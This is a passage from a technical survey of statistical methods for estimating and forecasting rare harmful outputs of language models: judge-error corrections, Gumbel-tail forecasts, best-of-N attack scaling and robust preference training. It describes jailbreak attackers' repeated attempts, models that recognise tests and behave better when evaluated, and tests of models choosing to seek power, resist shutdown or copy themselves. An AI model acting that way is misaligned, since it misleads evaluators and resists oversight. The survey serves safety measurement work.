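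In the example, this is (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 0.0001, which is correct. But the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the evaluator believes that the false-positive rate is 0.0009 instead of 0.001, the corrected harm rate doubles. If she believes it is 0.0011, the result is negative.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) works out when this correction is more precise than having people label a random sample. In the example, this requires the judge's false-positive rate to be below about 7 in 100,000, even if the judge could score unlimited answers for free. On a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbots, where the two outcomes are far more evenly balanced, none of the seven judges tested was accurate enough.

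Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that needs no separate error rates. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention* describes it, the evaluator averages the judge's scores over a large set of answers, and adds the average difference between human and judge on a small labelled set:

estimate = mean judge score (large set) + mean of (human label − judge score) (small set).

This estimate is unbiased if the labelled answers are a random sample of the same population. When harm is rare, however, almost all the differences are zero, and the estimate depends on how many false alarms happen to be in the small labelled set. With 10,000 labelled answers, the standard error in the example is about three times the harm rate.

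Lee and colleagues show that including more harmful answers in the labelled set biases the method. If half the labelled answers were harmful, the average difference would be about +0.05, and the estimated harm rate would be 5% instead of 0.01%. The correction by error rates avoids this problem because it measures sensitivity on harmful answers and false positives on harmless ones, whatever their proportions.

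Its own weakness is that a judge's error rates may not carry over from one model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined two judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. A judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. For one judge on biology questions, it was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using the error rates measured on one model for both could make the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. These judges assessed correctness, not harm, but Stanford AIMS Lab expects similar differences in safety tests, because some models refuse at length and others produce confused text that a judge may mistake for harm. Fiedler's measure is also not sufficient for rare events, since the judge in the example scores 0.899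 and still raises 11 false alarms for every harmful answer it catches.

Much of the testing of these corrections has been at higher rates. The simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), for instance, use true rates between 0.1 and 0.9. For the example with 1 harmful answer in 10,000, the formulas show how many human labels each approach would need to bring the standard error down to a fifth of the harm rate, if the judge's scores cost nothing:

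| Approach | Human labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label random answers | 250,000 | Cost |
| Correct by error rates | 3.1 million | Error rates may differ between models |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.5 million | Labelled set must have the same harm rate |
| Label flagged answers only | 225 | Omits harm that the judge misses |

Fiedler also tested a refined version of prediction-powered inference that gives the judge's scores less influence when they are noisy. In this case it would need only about 7% fewer labels than labelling random answers.

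Labelling only the flagged answers requires by far the fewest labels. The evaluator multiplies the flagged rate by the share of flags that people confirm, which is the correction in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. In the example this gives 0.00109 × 0.083, or about 9 in 100,000. The true rate is 10 in 100,000, and the difference is the harm that the judge failed to flag. She cannot easily confirm that this missed harm is so small. If people check 10,000 unflagged answers and find them all harmless, the rule of three shows only that the rate of missed harm is below 3 in 10,000, which is three times the total rate she is trying to measure.

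### Disagreement about what counts as harm

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this as an assumption and leave disagreement between raters to future work. A few disputed labels can change the estimate considerably when harm is rare, though they make little difference for common outcomes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reviewed 90 batches of labels from outside raters and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. If people confirm 83 of 1,000 flagged answers, a 5% disagreement affects 50 answers, so in the worst case it could move the estimated harm rate by 60%.

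Some of the disagreement comes from how harm is defined. Those raters counted an answer as harmful if the model complied, even if its instructions would not work. The StrongREJECT judge is instructed to give its highest score to answers that are specific, detailed and correct. If the raters had required usable instructions, they would have confirmed even fewer of the judge's flags. People can also disagree about whether a query is harmful. Stanford AIMS Lab cites a test set that lists a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful, so a model that gives ordinary advice would fail.

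*Embracing Ambiguity* (Long, 2026) proposes reporting the disagreement between groups of stakeholders as a number. Each group, such as moderators or a particular community of users, has its own estimate of the expected harm at a given model setting, and the disagreement index is the variance of these estimates. If three groups put the harm at 1, 2 and 9 in 10,000, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 3.6. An evaluator who saw only the mean would not know that one group expects much more harm than the other two. The framework also allows groups to differ in the queries they send, so a high index does not necessarily mean that they would judge the same answer differently. Long simulated the raters from public datasets and describes this as a way to find contentious settings before consulting real people.

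Changing the definition of harm can also make earlier samples unreliable. In one experiment with the story-writing model, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as harmful, which raised the probability of a harmful story from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. When they reused the importance samples from the stricter definition, the new estimate was 58% too low, because the proposal had learned to write the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted. The samples from the best versions of their own method, which all came from the original model, gave estimates within about 2% of the new value.

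## Forecasting risk over more queries and more attempts than were tested

An evaluator who has tested 1,000 queries may have to decide whether a model can safely answer 100 million. Even if she knows the exact elicitation probability of every test query, the most dangerous query in deployment is probably one she never saw. An attacker may also try a request 1,000 times when she tried it only 100. In both cases she has to extrapolate, and her forecast depends on her assumptions about the part of the distribution she has not observed.

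### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, forecast how risk grows with the number of queries. They use three measures. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.5. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad answer when the model answers each query once. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ,

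aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The measures can differ greatly for the same model. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is also only 1 in 100,000 and the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 0.5 is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk all depend on Q(n), defined so that one query in n has an elicitation probability of at least Q(n). Jones and colleagues use Q(n) as the forecast of worst-query risk. To forecast behaviour frequency, they find the n′ at which Q(n′) equals τ and take 1/n′ as the frequency. For aggregate risk, they simulate a deployment, drawing ordinary elicitation probabilities from the test results and the rarest ones from the forecast.

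### A line through the ten highest scores

With 1,000 test queries, the evaluator can read Q(100) off her results, but Q(100,000) lies beyond them. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a way to extend the results. According to its central theorem, if the rescaled maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family. They apply it to a transformed score,

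ψ = −log(−log p),

which increases with the elicitation probability p. Any value of ψ converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so the forecast can never exceed 1.

For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the probability that a score exceeds ψ is

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(ψ − μ)/β).

When ψ is high, ε is tiny and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost exactly ε. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

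log S(ψ) ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β = aψ + b.

The same line describes the upper tail of any distribution whose maximum is approximately Gumbel. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, the evaluator sets S to 1/n and solves for ψ:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

(Jones and colleagues print this with the sign of b reversed.) She estimates a and b by least squares from the ten highest test scores, hence the name "Gumbel-tail method".

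Suppose that the top 1% of test queries starts at an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the top 0.1% at 1 in 1,000. The scores are −2.220 and −1.933, so the score rises by 0.288 when the number of queries grows tenfold. Two more steps of the same size give a score of −1.357 at 100,000 queries, which is a probability of about 2%. In powers of ten, the probability goes from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, and a straight line means that the exponent shrinks by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

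| Queries | Exponent | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% |

The same line gives the behaviour frequency. The exponent reaches −1 at about 6.6 million queries, so roughly one query in 6.6 million should have an elicitation probability above 10%.

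The argument for choosing the Gumbel family is only suggestive. Jones and colleagues draw an analogy with training, where a model's loss falls as a power of the computation spent. Picking the riskiest of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p might fall as a power of n. The theorem does not guarantee a straight tail either. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that a normal distribution's tail is not straight on this plot, although its maximum tends to a Gumbel distribution. Whether the line is straight enough at the sample sizes evaluators use is therefore an empirical question.

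### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They forecast the risk for 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −log p, which is equivalent to fitting a normal distribution to all the scores. Ordinary queries mostly determine the shape of that fit, whereas the Gumbel-tail line depends only on the riskiest queries. The table shows the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

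| Measure | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. These errors are less serious than they sound, because most of the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to about 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal fit hardly improved with more queries.

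Underestimates matter most for safety, because they make a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%. The highest of n draws exceeds Q(n) about 63% of the time, so even an evaluator who knew Q(n) exactly would underestimate the risk more often than the 50% that Jones and colleagues give for an unbiased method. The Gumbel-tail method is therefore clearly cautious.

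Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this bias to how the method places scores on the plot. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, but averaged on a logarithmic scale, that score is about as rare as 1 in 1,780. The tenth highest is about 1 in 105, close to where the method places it. The top of the line is therefore too far to the left, which makes the scores seem to rise too quickly. A different placement rule would remove this part of the bias.

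No placement rule removes the noise. The ten highest scores span a tenfold range of rarity whatever the sample size, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to 100,000 extends the line by twice its length. In the worked example, the forecast of 2.1% would become 4.0% if the score rose a third faster and 0.9% if it rose a third more slowly.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because it can be calculated exactly from the model's token probabilities. But a model can output the same information in many other sentences. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword indicating that information. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

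The method also worked when nobody was trying to misuse the model. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet an assistant in fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 when no tested prompt had pushed the probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

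Angell and colleagues forecast risk on unseen queries without fitting a tail. Their estimates, from importance sampling, cover any harmful answer instead of one sentence. If a share F(τ) of test queries has an elicitation probability of at most τ, then

P(at least one of n new queries exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of test queries exceed 0.1, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries exceeds 0.1 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Angell and colleagues put a random 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests in the test set and forecast the worst case among the rest. The forecasts were close to the actual results at several thresholds.

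This task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the set of new queries was only a little over twice as large as the test set. With 25 paraphrases of each request, a random split also puts some wordings of nearly every request in both sets, so the result concerns new wordings of requests that had already been tested. The formula also cannot forecast anything worse than the worst test query. If no test query exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the Gumbel-tail method, which does not have this limit.

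### A kind of query that the sample lacks

The line can predict scores worse than any in the sample, but only if they follow the same trend. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of a kind the model handles very badly, such as requests in a rare dialect. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the sample contains none, the ten highest test scores all come from ordinary queries, and even a line that fits those scores well gives no information about the dialect.

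Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real prompts, using messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that the reply began with an offensive word. The forecasts were consistently too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 test prompts to 2,050 deployment prompts was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. That deployment was only about eight times the size of the test, a much smaller extrapolation than those of Jones and colleagues.

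A tail that bends upwards causes underestimates too, and a tail that bends downwards causes overestimates. An evaluator can check for a bend within her sample, but even more elaborate curve-fitting cannot reveal a kind of query that is absent from it.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In one experiment, the model had a secret password and attackers tried to extract it. Training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that altered the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

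A model whose risk is forecast accurately can still be unsafe. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out the part of the method that stops training from raising the risk, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The method also needs deployment-sized samples for training, and they tested it only on the kinds of task used in training.

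### More attempts at the same request

The other extrapolation keeps the requests fixed and increases the number of attempts at each. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, consider an attacker who makes N independent attempts at a harmful request and needs only one to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability θ, all N fail with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. When θ is the same for every request, this probability falls very quickly as N grows. At θ = 9%, for example, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

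In practice, θ varies greatly between requests. Feng and colleagues describe the variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). Averaging (1 − θ)ᴺ over this distribution gives the expected share of requests on which the attacker succeeds:

success after N attempts = 1 − [Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)],

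where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, this is approximately

1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the mean success rate at one attempt is 0.4/4.4, or 9%. The constant in the approximation is 1.69, so after 100 attempts the share of requests still resisting is 1.69/100^0.4, or 27%, and the attacker has succeeded on about 73%. After 1,000 attempts, success reaches 89%. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the resisting share by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. Progress is slower than with a uniform θ because the easy requests give way early and the remaining ones are mostly very resistant. (Feng and colleagues write in one place that a small α means rapid growth, but their formula implies the opposite.)

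*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derived this power law from the Beta distribution. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) then used it for forecasting in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They estimate α and β from the number of successes on each request, using the beta-binomial distribution to account for chance variation in those counts. This matters most for requests with no successes. An evaluator who used the observed rate would set θ to zero and predict that no attempt on such a request will ever succeed. But a request with θ = 0.001 has a 90% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts and only a 37% chance of producing none in 1,000. Kazdan and colleagues also recommend devoting a larger share of the attempts to the most resistant requests, since requests with θ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75 will both almost certainly produce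 a success long before the thousandth attempt.

Feng and colleagues obtained their best results by starting from the success rate they had measured after n attempts and using the Beta distribution only for the rate of growth:

forecast = 1 − (1 − success after n) × (n/N)^α.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests with three automated attack methods, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast success after 1,000. The average error over the twelve combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the method that uses observed rates without adjustment. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve results average 1.66.) In several combinations, success was already close to 100%, which left little room for forecasting error. The largest error was about six points, with a forecast of 82.5% and an actual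 rate of 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low.

A ranking based on one attempt can reverse as attempts increase, because success rates grow at different speeds. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them once about 1,000 answers had been sampled per query. A company that compares two models on one answer per query could therefore release the one that is more likely to give a harmful answer after many attempts.

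### What the first hundred attempts leave open

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that θ follows a Beta distribution. Suppose an evaluator makes one attempt at each request and half of the attempts succeed. Every request might have θ = 0.5, in which case almost all of them would succeed at least once within ten attempts. Or half the requests might have θ = 1 and the other half θ = 0, in which case further attempts would not make any more requests succeed. Her data would look the same in both cases, however many requests she tested.

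Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a general version of this. With n attempts per request, the counts of successes determine the success rate for any number of attempts up to n, but usually not for more. Testing more requests makes the estimates up to n more precise, but extending them beyond n requires more attempts per request.

They also give limits that hold for any distribution of θ. If a share r of requests resists n attempts, the share that resists N attempts lies between r^(N/n) and r. In the example, 27% of requests resist 100 attempts, so between 0.27¹⁰ (about 2 in a million) and 27% resist 1,000. Without the Beta assumption, the attacker's success rate after 1,000 attempts could be from 73% to almost 100%. These limits use only r from the test results and ignore sampling error. The full set of counts can narrow them considerably.

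Singh and Singh measured how precisely results from a few attempts can predict results from many more, using public data with 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems. With 16 attempts per problem and no sampling error, the largest possible share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was 1.5 times the smallest in the best of four cases and over 2,600 times the smallest in the worst. With 64 attempts per problem, the gap was only about 3% on the two harder mathematics tests.

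A Beta forecast can go wrong even when the data are informative. In one set of 127 school mathematics problems, the model solved each of 126 in more than 20% of attempts, but solved the other in only 13 of 10,000. The Beta forecast understated the share unsolved after 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85, because a smooth curve that fits the easy problems assigns almost no probability to one that hard. In a safety test, the same mistake would exaggerate the attacker's success. The forecasts of Feng and colleagues mostly erred the other way, so an evaluator cannot assume that the error will overstate the risk.

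### Attackers who learn from refusals

The scaling law also requires every attempt at a request to have the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Kazdan and colleagues say this excludes attackers who adapt their prompts to earlier answers. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. If the attacker learns enough from the first 50 refusals to raise the chance to 2% for each of the remaining 50 attempts, the figure is 78%. An evaluator who measured the success rate of the first 50 attempts exactly could still forecast 63%.

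By contrast, a provider that suspends accounts after repeated refusals lowers the risk. The forecast then needs a model of how the provider and the attacker respond to each other, which is the subject of adversarial risk analysis.

Jones and colleagues also limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt. In their tests, a model wrote all the queries from a fixed instruction, so the riskiest of 90,000 queries was a chance draw from one distribution. An attacker who keeps the most promising query and improves on it draws from a different distribution, so a line fitted to the original one does not put an upper limit on how risky that attacker's queries can become.

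A judge's false alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts, which can make an attack look more successful than it was. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on Llama-3.1-8B had a success rate after 1,000 attempts of 97.6% according to one judge and 88.0% according to another. The forecasts were based on each judge's verdicts, so their accuracy does not show which judge was right.

### Models that behave differently under test

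Both extrapolations assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries and left changes in their content to later work. When Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts in the password experiment from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by the usual overall measures and still differ by any amount at the extremes, if the deployment is large enough. An evaluator therefore learns little about the worst query from finding that her test queries resemble real traffic on average.

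A model that can tell when it is being tested creates a shift that is harder to notice. The test queries may cover the same topics in the same proportions as the deployment queries but still contain signs that they are tests, such as an unusually tidy scenario. If the model behaves better when it detects those signs, the test underestimates the elicitation probabilities for the same requests in deployment.

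How much this distorts a forecast depends on which queries the model recognises. Suppose it recognises a random 90% of test queries and never misbehaves on them. Only about 100 of 1,000 test queries are then informative, so the highest score is the highest of 100, not of 1,000. In the worked example, the evaluator would forecast a worst-query risk of 2.1% for 100,000 queries. The correct figure is 5.4%, which her line gives for a million queries. That error is moderate, and she could correct it if she knew the recognition rate.

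The damage to the forecast is much greater if the most dangerous test queries are also the easiest to recognise, because the scores that disappear are then the ones that should have determined the line. This is plausible, since few ordinary users write anything like those queries. If the model recognises every test query, a larger test set only makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. Repeating the attempts does not help either, because every attempt at a request contains the same signs that it is a test.

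Developers now treat this as a practical limit on what their tests can show. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended the alignment section to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be interpreted together with the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. The card also covers what OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming, in which the model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. Counting such passages gives at best a partial measure of how often the model recognises a test, since it may respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

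Queries from real use contain fewer of these signs. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past traffic or a small trial release, and updating the forecast after launch as new queries arrive. This would also show whether the highest scores still follow the line. But a trial release attracts few of the people who will later try hardest to misuse the model, so the sample may still miss the part of the distribution that matters most.

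## Optimising for the worst distribution near the data

An evaluator who expects her queries to change usually cannot say how. She can instead consider every distribution close to the one she tested, and find the one under which the model would do worst. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the option whose expected loss under that worst distribution is lowest. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the general form, which in simplified notation is

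min over θ of [ max over Q in U of E_Q(loss of θ) ].

Here θ is the choice, such as a system prompt or a model's weights, and U is the ambiguity set, which contains every distribution Q that the choice should withstand. DRO minimises the ordinary average loss if U contains only the tested distribution, and becomes the minimax rule if U contains every possible distribution.

### Sets that reweight the sample

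Most ambiguity sets contain all distributions within some radius of the test distribution P. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(x) ln[Q(x)/P(x)],

where the sum runs over all prompts x. Another is total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn P into Q.

We get CVaR if we define the set of distributions by a cap on how much more probable each prompt can become, instead of by a radius. If no prompt may become more than 1/α times as probable as it was, the worst distribution puts as much probability as the cap allows on the worst prompts. Its expected loss is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the original distribution, which is CVaR. For the otherwise perfect assistant that fails disastrously on one query in ten, a cap of five times allows the probability of that query to rise from 0.1 to 0.5, so the worst-case loss is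 0.5, the same as the CVaR over the worst fifth.

For a KL set, suppose that 10% of test prompts fail and the radius is 0.1. The worst distribution makes every failing prompt more common by the same factor, so the worst-case failure rate q solves

q ln(q/0.1) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.9) = 0.1,

which gives q = 0.257, or about 26%. Each failing prompt is 2.57 times as common as in the test and each of the others 0.83 times as common. The same equation gives the worst case for other failure rates and radii:

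| Failure rate in the test | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 26% | 50% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 13% | 22% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the main weakness of KL sets in safety work. If no test prompt failed, the worst-case failure rate is zero at every radius, because reweighting the sample cannot add failures to it. The evaluator can partly correct this by allowing for sampling error first. By the rule of three, 1,000 prompts without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.3%. A KL radius of 0.1 around a distribution with that rate gives a worst case of 5.2%.

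Total variation has the opposite problem. A radius of 0.1 lets a tenth of the probability move to any text, so if any failing prompt exists, the worst-case failure rate rises by 10 percentage points, however safe the model is. A rate of 10% becomes 20%, and a rate of zero becomes 10%. Practical algorithms avoid this by reweighting only the observed prompts, but then a model that failed on none of them again has a worst-case rate of zero.

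### Moving to text that nobody sampled

Wasserstein distance accounts for how similar two cases are. In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) compare it to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the effort depends on how much sand must move and how far. The person using it must supply a ground cost, the distance between any two points. The measure still works when two distributions have no cases in common, whereas the KL divergence is then infinite or undefined.

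Suppose that every test prompt is safe, and that the nearest text on which the model fails is at a distance of 2 from each of them. A Wasserstein radius of 0.1 allows an average movement of 0.1 per prompt, which is enough to move 5% of the probability to failing texts. If they were at a distance of 0.5, it could move 20%. The set therefore covers failures that the sample lacks, but to calculate the worst case someone has to find those texts or prove that none are near. (Certification methods for classifiers attempt such a proof for edits to a single prompt.)

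The distance must also track harm. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance, then

worst-case risk ≤ observed risk + L × radius.

This bound is useful only when L is small. Angell and colleagues tested one paraphrase that raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from almost zero to 0.28. If a measure of meaning puts the two wordings 0.1 apart, L is at least 2.8, and a radius of 0.1 adds at least 28 percentage points to the bound. A different measure might put the two wordings far apart, but it would also have to keep harmless rewordings close together. Zhu and colleagues list a badly specified ground cost among the choices that can make these methods fail. Nobody has yet shown that a general-purpose distance between texts tracks harm well enough.

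### Robust training from preferences

Most applications of DRO to language models change how the model is trained. Many of them start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, the reference model, and its loss for one pair is

−ln σ(β × [ln(ratio for the preferred answer) − ln(ratio for the rejected answer)]),

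where each ratio is the model's probability of the answer divided by the reference model's, σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and β is a constant. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626 once the preferred answer is twice as probable as before and the rejected one half as probable. Ordinary DPO minimises the average of this loss over the training pairs.

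Preferences differ between regions and social groups and change over time. For this reason, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, replace the average loss on the training data with the worst average loss over nearby distributions, where distance is measured by KL divergence or Wasserstein distance. The KL version weights each preference pair in proportion to exp(loss/τ), so a smaller τ concentrates training on the pairs with the highest loss. The Wasserstein version adds a penalty when small changes in the input change the loss sharply.

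The theoretical justification for that penalty assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of pairs, n, grows. Sampling error shrinks at that rate, but the difference between the people who labelled the data and the people who use the model does not shrink with more data. Xu and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified class of models, the error in the learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. To halve the bound on the error, a developer therefore needs 16 times as much data instead of four times. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could close the gap.

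They first trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated it on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the training mixture but much worse as the preferences moved away from it, while both robust versions stayed stable. They also trained Llama models on an automatic reward model's preferences and tested them on a public set of benchmarks. Of the two KL settings for the 8-billion-parameter model, the one that did better on instruction-following raised that score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered the multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36.

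Robustness to new preferences probably explains little of the mathematics result. After ordinary DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.03 in mathematics, lower than the 1-billion-parameter model's 0.08. This suggests that ordinary DPO damaged the larger model and that the robust version damaged it less.

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) use total variation, and apply it both to DPO and to the older method that first trains a reward model to score answers. At each step, their algorithm takes a small batch of training examples and finds the worst weights within the radius. They trained reward models based on Gemma-2B on 400,000 examples and tested them on RewardBench, where the model has to pick the better of two answers:

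| Radius | Average | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3 | 66.8 | 81.0 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 80.8 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 71.4 | 80.9 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 52.1 | 71.2 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 44.7 | 48.2 |

The best average is 0.6 points above that of ordinary training, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5, so the difference could be due to chance. Reasoning improved more clearly, and Mandal and colleagues say they do not know why. Safety did not improve at any radius. At a radius of 1, the set contains every weighting of the batch, so training uses only the worst example in the batch, and the resulting reward model does no better than random guessing.

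### Putting the doubt in the labels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that a set around the whole data distribution is too pessimistic, because it lets the worst case concentrate on prompts and answers that will hardly ever occur. They argue that developers can collect more prompts and answers, but that disagreement about which answer is better persists however much data they have. Their set therefore varies only the labels. If a share q of annotators prefers the first answer, the worst-case share is

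q ± √(ρ q(1 − q)),

within the limits of 0 and 1, where ρ is the radius and the sign is whichever makes the model's current preference look worse. With ρ = 0.1 and q = 0.8, a model that favours the first answer trains as if only 67% of annotators agreed with it. This discourages confidence where people disagree, and takes almost no extra computation.

If q is 1, however, the square root is zero and the label doesn't change. The method therefore can't correct a unanimous but mistaken panel, just as it can't add failures to a test that found none, because the set contains no other label. When each pair has only one label, as is common, the method is identical to ordinary DPO unless the developer first softens the labels, for example from 1 to 0.95. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends this treatment of uncertain labels from pairs to rankings of several answers.

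*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) keeps the sources of shift separate and gives each its own radius. The three radii limit changes in the proportions of user groups, in the prompts within a group, and in preferences. If two groups make up 90% and 10% of the data and have average losses of 0.1 and 0.4, the overall loss is 0.13. A total-variation radius of 0.2 on the proportions allows them to shift to 70% and 30%, which raises the overall loss to 0.19. Developers often know something about which proportions of users are plausible, so this radius is easier to justify than one for text in general. For prompts, Jian and Yang still have to perturb embeddings, and a perturbed embedding may not correspond to any text a person could type.

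### Reweighting adversarial training

Adversarial training shows a model attacks and trains it to refuse them. Searching for attacks word by word is slow, so recent methods perturb the prompt's embeddings in whatever direction makes the harmful answer more probable. They then average the loss over all the perturbed prompts. WARDEN, which Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replaces this average with the worst case in a KL set. For a radius ε, and leaving out a small stabilising term, the training loss is

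min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λε + λ ln(mean of exp(loss/λ)) ].

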